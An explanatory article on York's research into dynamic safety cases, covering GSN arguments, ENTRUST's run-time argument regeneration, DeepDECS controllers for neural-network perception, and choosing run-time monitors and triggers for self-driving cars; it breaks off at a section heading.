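# The University of York's work on dynamic safety cases and through-life assurance

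## Why safety cases go out of date, and the 2015 proposal to keep them current

A safety case is an organised argument that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose and in stated conditions, together with the evidence behind it. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one before the authorities will approve them. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and its conceptual basis to the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard insisted on an explicit, detailed argument. "Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers arguments about requirements other than safety, such as security.

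Engineers normally write a safety case before the system enters service, so much of it consists of predictions about how often a part will fail, how operators will behave and what conditions the system will meet. Through-life assurance means keeping justified confidence in a system's safety for as long as people use it. Engineers design a dynamic safety case so that they can check and revise it as operational data arrive. The term comes from *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), by Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center in California and Ibrahim Habli of York.

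### How a safety argument fits together

Many safety engineers draw their arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that links claims, strategies, context and evidence. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give a small example for a computer-based control system. The claim at the top is that the control system is safe. Two sub-claims support it:

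- The designers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every hazard they identified. The evidence includes a formal verification (a mathematical proof) that one hazard cannot occur, and a fault tree analysis, which calculates how component failures combine, putting another hazard below one chance in a million per year.
- The developers wrote the software with a degree of rigour that matches those hazards. The evidence is a record of the development process, such as audits of tools and tests.

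Context boxes beside the claims point to the list of hazards, the tolerable levels of risk and the standard that defines "rigour". The claims hold only relative to that context.

An argument pattern is a diagram of this kind with placeholders for details such as the control system, its hazards and its risk targets, so another team can use the same structure for a different machine. The idea came from design patterns in software engineering, which in turn drew on the work of the architect Christopher Alexander. Habli and colleagues note that engineers have reported very little reuse of patterns, mainly because few publish their experiences.

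### Three ways a good case becomes false

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for a neural network that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The argument uses this recall of 95.66% as evidence for its claim about the detector's performance. A manufacturer could put the detector in a self-driving car and rely on the same figure.

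The surroundings may change. If road contractors switch to cones of another shape or colour, the test images no longer represent the road, even though the car is the same. The manufacturer may also retrain the detector, perhaps to improve it at night, and then the 95.66% figure applies to software that is no longer in the car. Even if the cones and the software stay the same, the detector may miss one cone in ten on real roads because the tests were too easy.

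A new cone or a retrained detector makes a true claim false. If the tests were too easy, the claim was already false on the first drive, but nobody knew. In all three situations, the written safety case still looks as convincing as it did when it was approved.

*Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour*, University of York guidance for developers of autonomous systems, says that the parts of a safety case engineers construct during design may prove "incorrect, inapplicable or insufficient" in operation. It attributes this to emergent behaviour and to the changes people make in response to market demands, hazardous conditions or failures.

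The guidance belongs to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which the University of York founded in 2018 with Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering-safety charity. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy succeeded it in 2024. The 2015 paper on dynamic safety cases predates the programme by three years, and York's research on keeping safety cases up to date is older still.

### Maintaining a safety case by hand

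Kelly and McDermid wrote at the end of the 1990s with funding from Rolls-Royce, whose safety engineers had described their difficulties to them. Standards already required operators to revise their safety cases but offered little advice on how. Revision was difficult because the parts of a safety case depend on one another, so one change may force many others. Engineers had to trace this "ripple effect" through poorly structured documents. Two engineers could trace it differently, and neither could be sure of having found every change needed.

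Their remedy uses the links in a GSN diagram to trace what depends on what. In the "damage phase", an engineer recognises a change, marks the claim, evidence or context that it calls into question, and follows the links to see what else might be affected. Doubt about a piece of evidence extends to the claims that rely on it. Doubt about context affects more of the argument, because context applies to the claim it is attached to and to every claim beneath that one. In the "recovery phase", the engineer chooses a repair and works back down from the highest damaged claim to the evidence. If the repair damages another part of the argument, the process starts again.

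Their example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within 5 seconds. Two separate pieces of evidence support the claim that it does: an analysis of the program code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. After the safety case is accepted, engineers discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The 2.7-second figure is no longer supported, which casts doubt on the 5-second claim. The test result still supports that claim comfortably, so the engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while. It would be better to correct the tool and run the analysis again. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, one sub-claim needs a new number and the 5-second claim still holds.

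Kelly and McDermid draw design advice from such cases. A margin between what a claim requires and what the evidence shows acts like a car's crumple zone and absorbs a change before it travels further up the argument. Independent kinds of evidence protect a claim if any one of them is lost.

The method remains manual at two points. Somebody has to notice the change, and although software can then highlight everything it might affect, an engineer has to judge which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab, where a change could easily be missed. The safety argument depends on drivers heeding the buzzer, perhaps without stating so. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption fails even though the train hasn't changed and there is no paperwork to prompt a review.

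### The 2015 proposal

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed connecting the safety case to the system's operation, so that data would expose such changes. *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli's slides based on the paper, lists four attributes of a dynamic safety case. Continuity means treating safety as a matter of operation as well as design. Proactivity means looking for precursors of hazardous behaviour as well as faults and failures. Computability means assessing current confidence from operational data, which probably requires a high degree of automation and formality, though Habli puts a question mark after that point. Updatability means the argument may stay partly unfinished, provided it is well formed and its open tasks are marked.

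The life cycle has four steps, which repeat for as long as the system runs.

**Identify.** Engineers look for assurance deficits, meaning sources of uncertainty, in the existing argument. They then map each deficit to one or more assurance variables, which are properties of the system or its environment to watch. For the cone detector, a deficit might be doubt about whether the test images resemble real roadworks, and a variable might be the rate of missed cones.

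**Monitor.** That list determines which data to collect, including operational and maintenance data, incident reports and safety management records. A monitor converts one or more assurance variables, over a stated period, into a number or an entry from a fixed set. Some of the resulting indicators are lagging, such as a count of accidents, and others are leading, such as a rise in doubtful detections before any accident.

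**Analyse.** This step compares the values with the thresholds that engineers set for each deficit. Crossing a threshold changes the confidence in the associated claim, and because claims support one another, that change has to be carried through the rest of the argument. Habli suggests Bayesian reasoning for this, again with a question mark. The result is a revised level of confidence for each affected claim.

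**Respond.** Low confidence may require changes to the system, its environment, the safety case, or several of these. The response follows update rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. When writing these rules, engineers consider how strongly the new data affect confidence, which responses they have already planned, how much automation is available, and how urgently a response is needed.

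The paper's example comes from aviation. Part of the argument assumes that traffic density stays below some number *n*. If a monitor shows that it does not, one sample rule removes that branch of the argument by replacing each element that depends on the assumption with an empty one. If confidence in a claim drops below a threshold, another rule collects the evidence the claim traces to and creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect it.

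The traffic rule automates the damage phase of Kelly and McDermid's process and leaves recovery to people. Deleting a branch shows that a claim has lost its support, but somebody still has to find new support or restrict the flights. Engineers must also make many of the judgements earlier, deciding before deployment which assumptions could fail and what should happen if they do. The proposal helps less with a danger that nobody listed. Habli replies that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually exists but is hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority.

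### What four pages left unbuilt

The paper is a four-page conference paper that, according to its abstract, covers only the key elements needed to "move towards a formalization". Habli's slides list unanswered questions about the steps: how to pick the most important deficits, and whether rewriting arguments needs a new theory. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credited Denney, Pai and Habli with the idea of a dynamic safety case but found that the foundational research did not explain how to define the monitors concretely, collect the information at run time, link violations to the safety case or respond to them, tasks that make up most of the cycle.

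Researchers at York and NASA Ames have since built parts of the 2015 proposal. At York, Radu Calinescu's group worked on regenerating the argument at run time, and Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy worked on choosing what to monitor. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), from NASA Ames, showed argument updates in the software tool AdvoCATE. An engineer attaches a condition to a piece of evidence, for example that a signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. The tool colours the evidence green, orange or red as data come in, then uses those colours to update the claims above it. A claim turns green only if all the claims beneath it are green, and under the strict setting a single red one turns it red. One test case is an aircraft that taxis using a camera and a neural network. The network's training covered clear and overcast weather, but the aircraft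 then meets a runway intersection with no centreline.

In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) were still proposing a framework to connect safety measurements to the parts of a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several limits on dynamic safety cases for AI, including a continuous overload of evidence, the computational complexity of updating arguments automatically and the lack of common standards.

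### Was the argument invalid all along?

Some engineers would reject the idea of keeping a safety case current. In the traditional view, as Denney, Menzies and Pai summarise it, people should not update an argument frequently, and if operation forces an update, the argument was invalid to begin with. "Traditionally, a safety case is a static thing," Denney told NASA for *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), adding that it ought to be an active document.

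The traditional view is right about some revisions. The reactor's timing analysis was unsound from the day the flawed tool produced it, and a cone detector that always missed one cone in ten never met its claim. The view is wrong about the new cones and the retrained network, because the original claim was about particular cones and particular software, and was true of them. Engineers cannot avoid errors in the original case by trying harder before launch. Kelly and McDermid considered later updating "almost inevitable" even if neither the system nor the regulations change, because a case written before operation has to rely on estimates. Operators need a correct argument whether the original was wrong from the start or became out of date.

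A better reason to be wary of frequent revision is that a team could keep adjusting its safety case until it fits disappointing data. Kelly and McDermid tell engineers to consider weakening the requirement as one possible repair, so a dynamic case needs some limit that updates cannot change.

Denney, Menzies and Pai give a rule for revising risk estimates. Suppose the designers estimate the probability of an unwanted event as *p*, equivalent to *m* events in *N* missions or simulation runs. Over the next *k* missions, they should expect about *k* × *p* events. If the count is no higher than that number, rounded to the nearest integer, the estimate stays the same. If a larger number, *x*, occurs, the new estimate is (*m* + *x*) / (*N* + *k*). For example, with 2 events in 1,000 runs, *p* is 0.002, and the designers should expect 1 event in the next 500 missions. If 4 occur, the estimate rises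 to 6 in 1,500, or 0.004.

Engineers put the new estimate into a model of the whole accident sequence and compare the resulting risk with a target level of safety. If the risk has grown but remains under the target, the operator may strengthen the safeguards or accept it. If it exceeds the target, operation stops. A higher estimate allows more events before the next revision. At 0.004, the following 500 missions may bring 2 events without prompting one. Without a fixed target, safety could therefore decline slowly through a series of updates that each seemed routine.

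### Do safety cases work at all?

A more basic doubt, raised at York itself, is whether safety cases improve safety more than the same money and effort would elsewhere. Habli and colleagues, whose work the Assuring Autonomy International Programme part-funded, looked for research on this question and found very little. The main study, a NASA report by Rinehart and others, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their experience. Accounts of large projects that used safety cases were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Critics had offered plausible reasons for doubt, such as confirmation bias, since people whose job is to argue that a system is safe may overlook signs that it is not. Some critics preferred detailed, prescriptive standards.

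Good evidence on whether safety cases work is hard to gather because few real ones are public, companies seldom share data, and no firm wants to pay for the same safety work twice to provide a comparison. Most other safety methods lack good evidence too. Habli and colleagues do not conclude from this that safety cases fail. They ask for an explicit theory of how a safety case changes what engineers do, one that studies could then test against rival theories.

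They sketch one such study for aircraft software. It would compare a GSN safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that the aviation software standard DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether the safety case helped engineers understand how software failures contribute to hazards, and then count safety events caused by software over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes hardly any difference for a conventional wheel-braking system but reduces events for an autonomous taxiing system. If so, safety cases would be worth the effort mainly for the novel systems that dynamic safety cases are meant for.

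Hawkins, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, has since described a method to counter confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise. The method addresses bad practice, but evidence that safety cases work is missing for good practice too, and for the 2015 proposal. The proposal's aviation example only illustrates the method, and by the standard of Habli and colleagues, such a case study has explanatory value but no external validity. Monitoring would fill part of the gap because it tests individual claims against data, which a static safety case does not do. But a count of missed cones measures how well the detector works and cannot show whether the safety case prevented a crash.

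Habli and colleagues suggest that too much formal notation and automation could hinder communication between the people involved and mask the uncertainties that are hardest to formalise. They also say safety cases may work partly because writing them by hand helps engineers understand their system better. A dynamic safety case removes some of that work, and they recommend observing engineers on real projects to learn how much the manual work contributes.

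## Calinescu's method for regenerating the argument at run time

The 2015 proposal left people to repair a damaged safety argument. Radu Calinescu, a computer scientist at York, and his colleagues automated that repair for self-adaptive systems, software that changes its own settings or structure when conditions change. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues named the method ENTRUST in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2018). Their co-authors included Habli, who had helped write the 2015 paper, and Kelly, who had worked on the manual method with McDermid.

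Each time the system reconfigures itself, ENTRUST generates a new version of the argument and stores it with the earlier ones. Auditors can look up why the system was in a particular configuration, and where regulations require human supervision, an operator can read the new argument before approving a major change. Calinescu and his colleagues use the term "assurance case" because their requirements cover throughput, energy and cost as well as safety.

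### The control loop and the model checkers

ENTRUST adds a MAPE loop (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) to an existing system. The monitor reads the sensors. The analyser checks whether the system still meets its requirements and, if not, finds a configuration that would. The planner lists the steps needed to reach that configuration, and the executor carries them out.

The analyser uses probabilistic model checking, which automatically calculates whether a mathematical model with random behaviour meets a stated requirement. The models are typically Markov chains, which consist of states and a probability or rate for each move between them. Engineers can define the states in advance but don't know all the probabilities or rates, so they leave some as parameters that the monitor fills in during operation. A tool called PRISM then calculates quantities such as the probability of finishing a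 task or the expected energy use.

A second tool, UPPAAL, checks the loop itself. Engineers model the loop's four parts as timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks, and UPPAAL checks properties across every state the automata can reach.

### Seven stages

The first five stages take place before the system starts work, and software carries out the last two.

1. **Develop the models.** Engineers adapt ready-made UPPAAL templates for the control loop and write incomplete Markov models of the system and its surroundings.
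2. **Verify the controller.** UPPAAL checks nine generic properties, for example that the controller never deadlocks and that a plan always follows when the system violates its requirements. It also checks a failsafe requirement specific to the application.
3. **Fill in part of the argument.** Engineers insert the UPPAAL results into a GSN argument pattern and leave placeholders for evidence that does not exist yet.
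4. **Build the controller.** Engineers combine the verified models with a reusable platform that runs the models directly. Nobody has to translate them into program code and then show that the translation is correct.
5. **Deploy the system.** The authors recommend starting in a failsafe configuration.
6. **Adapt.** The loop updates the Markov models with sensor data, and PRISM checks the possible configurations.
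7. **Complete the argument.** The platform puts the PRISM results and the details of the new configuration into the placeholders.

The pattern's top claim is that the system satisfies its requirements. Two sub-claims support it: the current configuration satisfies the requirements, and the controller will find another configuration if it stops doing so.

| Claim | Evidence | When it enters the argument |
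|---|---|---|
| The control loop works correctly | UPPAAL results | Before deployment |
| The failsafe always works | UPPAAL results | Before deployment |
| The reusable platform works | Tests of the platform and the track record of both tools | Before deployment, and reusable in other systems |
| The current configuration meets the other requirements | PRISM results | After each reconfiguration |
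| The controlled system carries out commands correctly | A separate, conventional argument | Outside ENTRUST |

### An underwater vehicle with a failing sensor

The main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean with three sensors, all measuring the same thing, such as salinity. The controller can switch each sensor on or off and change the vehicle's speed. It has four requirements:

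- **R1 (throughput):** take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements every 10 metres.
- **R2 (energy):** use no more than 120 joules on the sensors every 10 metres.
- **R3 (cost):** among the configurations that meet R1 and R2, use the one with the lowest cost.
- **R4 (safety):** if the controller finds no such configuration within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, reduce the speed to zero.

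The cost is *w*₁*E* + *w*₂/*s*, where *E* is the energy the sensors use over 10 metres and *s* is the speed. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ express how much the operator cares about saving the battery and finishing quickly. In the example they are 1 and 200.

The Markov model of each sensor includes its measurement rate, the energy used per measurement and the probability that a measurement is accurate, which depends on the vehicle's speed. PRISM calculates the expected number of accurate measurements and the expected energy use over the time the vehicle needs to travel 10 metres.

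At first the vehicle travels at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on. Sensor 3 then deteriorates from 4 measurements per second to 1. At the same settings, the vehicle would take only 13 accurate measurements every 10 metres. The monitor detects the new rate, and PRISM checks 147 configurations, which combine 21 speeds with the seven ways to have at least one sensor on. The analyser discards those that break R1 or R2 and calculates the cost function for the rest. The configuration with the lowest value uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. The executor switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off and then raises the speed.

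Finally, the platform updates the argument. The claim about R1 now refers to the new configuration, supported by a PRISM result of 21 accurate measurements against the 20 required. The R4 branch needs no new evidence, because UPPAAL showed before the mission that the failsafe works in any configuration.

If R1 required more than 50 measurements, no configuration would satisfy both R1 and R2, so the vehicle would stop and the controller would store the PRISM results showing that there was no alternative. The vehicle also stops if the analysis takes longer than 2 seconds. It then waits until the controller finds a suitable configuration, perhaps because a sensor has recovered, or until a person sends new instructions.

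The margin is one measurement because of the cost function. With the same sensors on, a faster vehicle takes less time and uses less energy to cover each 10 metres, so R3 favours higher speeds until R1 rules them out. An optimiser of this kind uses up the margin that Kelly and McDermid recommended.

The figure of 21 is also an average. If accurate measurements came at independent random moments, more than a third of 10-metre stretches would have fewer than 20, even though R1 would appear as satisfied in the argument. Engineers who need at least 20 on nearly every stretch would have to write R1 as a probability.

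### Simulated faults and a currency-trading system

Calinescu and colleagues ran the vehicle's controller in a simulator for 2,100 simulated seconds, during which sensors degraded and recovered. The controller changed the configuration after each fault and restored the original after each recovery. A vehicle that kept its original configuration would have dropped to 13, 15 and 7 accurate measurements per 10 metres during the three faults. The researchers also ran 30 experiments for each number of sensors from three to six, with random cost weights and energy figures. The controller used a configuration that met R1 to R3 whenever one existed and stopped the vehicle when none did.

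Their second system was a prototype of currency-trading software used by a European brokerage. It calls on six services, such as market analysis and order placement, and has two interchangeable providers for each, which gives 64 configurations. A run must succeed with a probability of at least 0.9, and the services must take no more than 5 seconds in total. If the controller can't find a suitable configuration within 2 seconds, the software skips the order service to avoid trading on stale data. In one test, PRISM checked all 64 configurations after a market-data provider recovered from a fault. The cheapest acceptable one had a reliability of 0.926, and that figure went into the new argument.

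The UPPAAL checks typically took a few minutes per property and never more than 12 minutes, and engineers need to run them only once. At run time, PRISM took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system on a laptop. Both systems have a 2-second limit, so a slower computer could send the trading system into its failsafe even when a good configuration exists. Calinescu and his colleagues consider the delay acceptable where faults are much rarer than checks and the system can safely wait in its failsafe.

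Checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system, and the authors put the practical limit at hundreds of configurations. Six sensors at the same 21 speeds would already give 1,323. In earlier work on a similar vehicle, some of the authors had stored recent results and checked likely future configurations in advance, which made selection more than ten times faster in many scenarios. They had not yet added these techniques to ENTRUST.

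These experiments support the claim that the controller adapts correctly in simulation. The evidence that the arguments are valid is weaker. Calinescu and colleagues compared them with guidelines from safety standards and judged them to be well structured and directly supported, but no regulator or independent assessor reviewed them. They acknowledge that they tested only simplified versions of two systems and that their own three research groups did all the evaluation. They planned a controlled experiment to test whether other engineers could use the method.

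### What the argument takes for granted

ENTRUST assumes that the requirements are complete and correctly formalised and that the controlled system works. Other parts of the safety case have to establish both assumptions. For instance, none of the vehicle's four requirements covers collisions, so if the vehicle drifted into a shipping lane, the platform could go on producing arguments that every requirement was met.

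The structure of the argument also stays the same. In both case studies, an update changed only a few items of evidence and the configuration details in the surrounding claims. The method keeps the old claim and changes the machine until the claim is true again. This prevents the software from weakening a requirement to fit disappointing data, but also from adding a claim about a new hazard. Calinescu and his colleagues say ENTRUST satisfies the principles of the 2015 proposal, though that proposal also described rules that would alter the argument's structure.

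A wrong model is harder to notice than a missing requirement, because the evidence comes from the model. The vehicle's monitor reads the rate of measurements but not their accuracy. At 3.2 metres per second, sensors 1 and 2 take about 28 measurements every 10 metres, of which about 75%, or 21, are accurate according to the model. If marine growth on the sensors lowered the true share to 60%, the vehicle would collect about 17 accurate measurements. The rates would be unchanged, so the monitor would not start a new analysis, and the figure in the argument would still be 21, which PRISM had calculated correctly from a model that no longer matched the vehicle.

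Calinescu and colleagues point to techniques for building Markov models from system logs and updating their parameters from observations. The argument bases the models' accuracy on a claim that the engineers followed a suitable development process, and the engineers must support that claim separately. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) is about the related task of estimating such parameters from data. Better estimates would help with the fouled sensors if something on board measured accuracy, but they would not make up for a state missing from the model, such as one in which two sensors interfere with each other.

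### Controllers that allow for a neural network's mistakes

The two ENTRUST systems contained no learned components. Calinescu turned to such components in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), written with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper's method, DeepDECS, came from the Safe-SCAD demonstrator project, according to the University of York's *Demonstrator project publishes new method for assuring safety of autonomous systems*. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme helped to fund it.

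Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) gave a full account in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*. Their main example is a mobile robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. At each waypoint, a neural network classifies the robot as on a collision course or not, and the controller decides whether to wait. The robot must have a probability of at least 0.9 of completing its journey without a collision, and the designers also want the journey to be short.

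DeepDECS first measures how often the network is wrong, separately for test inputs that pass an extra check and those that fail it. An input passes one such check if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8, and another if small changes to the input would not change the network's answer. With the confidence check alone, 28,843 of 49,000 test inputs passed. When the robot was not on a collision course, the network was right for 95% of the inputs that passed and 50% of those that failed. When the robot was on a collision course, the figures were 93% and 89%.

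The second step adds these error rates to a Markov model that originally assumed perfect perception. The third step searches for a controller, which needs a probability of waiting in each case it can face. With one check there are four cases, because the network can give either of two answers and the input can pass or fail the check. The researchers tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each probability, and used PRISM to calculate the collision risk and journey time for all 14,641 combinations. They discarded those that did not meet the 0.9 requirement and kept the best trade-offs between safety and speed.

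In simulation, the controllers that used both checks came closest to the performance possible with perfect perception, and those that used neither did worst. The researchers also designed controllers on the assumption that the network was always right. The predicted results for these controllers typically differed from the actual ones, which is another example of the wrong-model problem. The predictions were too pessimistic because the network raised many false alarms, but a network that missed collisions could make them too optimistic.

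DeepDECS corrects the model for known errors, but it cannot detect that the error rates have changed. It assumes that the test inputs represent those the robot will encounter and that the network does not learn during operation. The simulator gave the other machine a top speed of 2 units per second, so the measured error rates might not hold for a faster one. The same problem would arise with the new traffic cones and the retrained detector. The extra checks run on every input during operation and indicate to the controller how reliable each answer is, but the probabilities used for this come from tests before deployment. DeepDECS also produces only a controller and does not generate or update a safety argument. Engineers could use its results as evidence in one, but they would have to link the results to the argument themselves.

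Calinescu's later work also addressed imperfect perception. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which he wrote with Păsăreanu, Mangal and others, describes how to estimate a vision network's error probabilities without access to its internal workings. This method too requires representative test images for every state the system can be in. He also co-wrote *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) with Scarbro, Imrie and others. A shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions, and conformal methods replace a single answer with a set that contains the correct one with a chosen probability.

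### Regenerating arguments during design

The closest recent counterpart to ENTRUST comes from outside York, from the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that covers a system's design, operation and later modification. They have built the design part, and they cite ENTRUST as related research.

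Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility. It slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. Engineers keep a file of the properties they want to verify. Each time they save it, a software plugin runs PRISM and generates a new GSN argument with one sub-claim per property. The plugin does not respond to anything that happens to the robot, whereas in ENTRUST a change in the working system starts the update. Monitors that would reopen a claim during operation are future work, as is support for learned components.

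The example also shows how an error in formalising a requirement can enter a generated argument. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its cautious mode. The formula they give PRISM requires only that the robot will, at some point, be in cautious mode while radiation is at warning level. A robot that ignored its first five warnings and obeyed the sixth would therefore satisfy the formula, while one that would always respond correctly would fail if it might never meet such radiation. The plugin copies the formula and its result into the argument, so an engineer still has to check that the formula matches the claim.

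## Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method for choosing what to monitor

Calinescu's underwater vehicle did not monitor the accuracy of its sensors, so its argument could have become false without anyone noticing. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (2023), Hawkins and Ryan Conmy proposed a way to find such gaps before a system enters service. In their view, engineers usually monitor whatever information is available or rely on judgement alone. In their method, engineers go through the finished safety case and look for ways each part could prove wrong in operation.

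### From a claim to a trigger

The engineers start with a complete safety case in GSN, which they might have written with York's SACE guidance. For each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, they take five steps:

1. Think of an event that could foreseeably happen in operation and would defeat this part of the argument. Write it as a challenge claim, for example that the vehicle has changed since the tests.
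2. Name the counter-evidence that would support the challenge claim, such as a report that a garage has fitted a new sensor.
3. Choose a monitor that would reveal the counter-evidence. It can be a device on the vehicle or a procedure, such as checking maintenance records.
4. Choose a criterion, meaning the quantity or kind of change by which to judge what the monitor picks up.
5. Set a trigger, the threshold or event at which the monitored quantity counts as counter-evidence.

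The first two steps produce an operational dialectic argument, which is a safety argument that engineers have annotated before deployment with challenges that could arise in operation. In GSN, a dotted arrow runs from each challenge to the element it attacks. Every challenge is hypothetical at first, but if counter-evidence supporting it turns up later, it becomes valid and may defeat that part of the argument.

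The diagram shows engineers why each monitor is there and which claims have no monitor. But the first step still depends on them foreseeing dangers, so the method, like the 2015 proposal, provides no monitor for any they miss.

### Missed pedestrians, new software and an old calibration

The paper's example is part of a safety case for a self-driving car. The claim is that the car's object detector meets a safety requirement called SR1. One branch of the argument is that the detector passed its tests, the test cases covered the conditions in which the car will drive, and the test vehicle was sufficiently like the real one. The other branch is that design and development were sound, and its evidence includes a design review that found no hazardous errors.

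Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list nine items of counter-evidence for this and related parts of the case, including these five:

| Counter-evidence | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the object detector | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | Rate exceeds the test result by 10% |
| Operating conditions | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours | Images fall outside the range of the tests |
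| Software update | Version of the detection software | Any change to the software | An unapproved version is running |
| Camera maintenance | Calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than 6 months |
| Camera drift | Drift in the images | Rate of drift | Faster than the design assumed |

The software trigger needs only one observation, because a car is either running an approved version or not. However, the trigger is based on the challenge claim that the software has changed since deployment, which is also true after an approved update. If the manufacturer approved a retrained detector without repeating the tests, the trigger would not fire, even though the old results no longer applied. The approval process therefore has to include a check of the safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, covers part of this. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for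 the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, companies following the standard should record which version their monitoring data come from and consider whether an update needs new indicators.

The calibration trigger fires six months after the last calibration, even if the camera is still accurate. It would not fire early if something knocked the camera out of line a day after calibration, so the drift monitor is meant to catch faults that develop between calibrations.

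The pedestrian trigger is a rate, so the operator has to collect data over many miles before it means anything.

### Why the trigger can fire while the car still meets its requirement

The pedestrian trigger compares performance on the road with performance in tests. In the example, the detector did comfortably better in tests than SR1 requires. The paper gives no figures, but suppose SR1 allows 4 misses per 1,000 miles and the detector missed 2 per 1,000 miles in tests. The trigger is then 2.2. If the fleet records 3, the trigger fires although the detector still meets SR1.

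Hawkins and Ryan Conmy intend the trigger to fire before the detector breaches SR1, so that engineers have time to investigate. A rate well above the tested one suggests that the roads, the cars or the tests differ from their description in the safety case. The trigger protects the kind of margin that Kelly and McDermid recommended.

The example's wording does not quite fit this purpose. Its challenge claim is that observed performance fails to satisfy SR1, but a rate of 3 does satisfy SR1 and instead challenges the claim that the test cases were sufficient. UL 4600 defines a safety performance indicator (SPI) more strictly, as a metric with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, although the claim can also be false when the metric is within its limit. Under that definition, the threshold of 2.2 belongs to the claim about the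 tests and the threshold of 4 to the claim about SR1, and a company could use both.

### How many miles the trigger needs

In the paper's example, the operator counts the misses over a set distance of 1,000 miles and compares the result with the trigger. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how often chance alone would set it off. Suppose the true rate is 2 misses per 1,000 miles, exactly as in the tests, and each miss is independent of the others. The number of misses in 1,000 miles then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2:

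P(3 or more misses) = 1 − e⁻²(1 + 2 + 2²/2) ≈ 0.32

Since 3 is the smallest whole number above 2.2, the trigger would fire in about 32% of 1,000-mile windows with nothing wrong.

Chance affects the miss rate less over longer distances. Over 135,000 miles, the expected number of misses is 270, and the count would exceed that by more than 10% only about 5% of the time. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day would take two weeks to cover that distance. That would be too long to wait if the detector suddenly became much worse, so the operator could add a cruder daily trigger. The expected number of misses for the same fleet is 20 a day. A trigger set at 30 would fire on about 2% of normal days, but on about 95% of days if the miss rate doubled.

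The tested rate needs a large sample too. If it came from 2 misses in 1,000 test miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.2 to 7.2 misses per 1,000 miles, and a 10% change would be meaningless. Real misses probably also cluster, for instance on a foggy evening, which would make false alarms more common than these figures imply.

### Counting pedestrians that the car did not detect

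The operator also has to find out when the detector misses something. Testers can label every pedestrian in a recording and compare the labels with the detector's output, but a car on the road has no labels to compare against. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) call these misses silent in *TRIM*, because the planning software gets no sign that an object is missing.

Yatbaz and colleagues trained a monitor to recognise likely misses from a lidar (laser ranging) detector's internal activity. Their test set had 6,019 frames from recorded drives, and in 918 of them the detector had missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car. When they set their best monitor to catch 95% of those frames, it also flagged 75.9% of the frames without a miss. It therefore raised about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, so roughly 18% of its alarms were correct, compared with 15% if frames were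 flagged at random. They recommend using the monitor only alongside other evidence.

Other methods would find some of the misses. A car might detect a pedestrian late and calculate that it should have detected them earlier, or its lidar might pick up somebody the camera missed. If none of the car's software detected a pedestrian, the operator would probably learn of it only from an accident or by paying people to label a sample of recordings.

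An incomplete count makes the trigger fire too late. If the operator records only half the detector's misses, the true rate has to reach 4.4 per 1,000 miles before the recorded rate reaches 2.2. By then, the detector has exceeded the limit of 4 assumed above. The operator therefore has to count misses on the road as thoroughly as in the tests, or estimate how many it overlooks.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as a miss. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the car's tracking software loses a stopped car ahead only after the detector has missed it 9 times in a row, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. Engineers would record 14 misses before that crash if they counted failed detections, but only one if they counted lost objects.

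### What happens after a trigger fires

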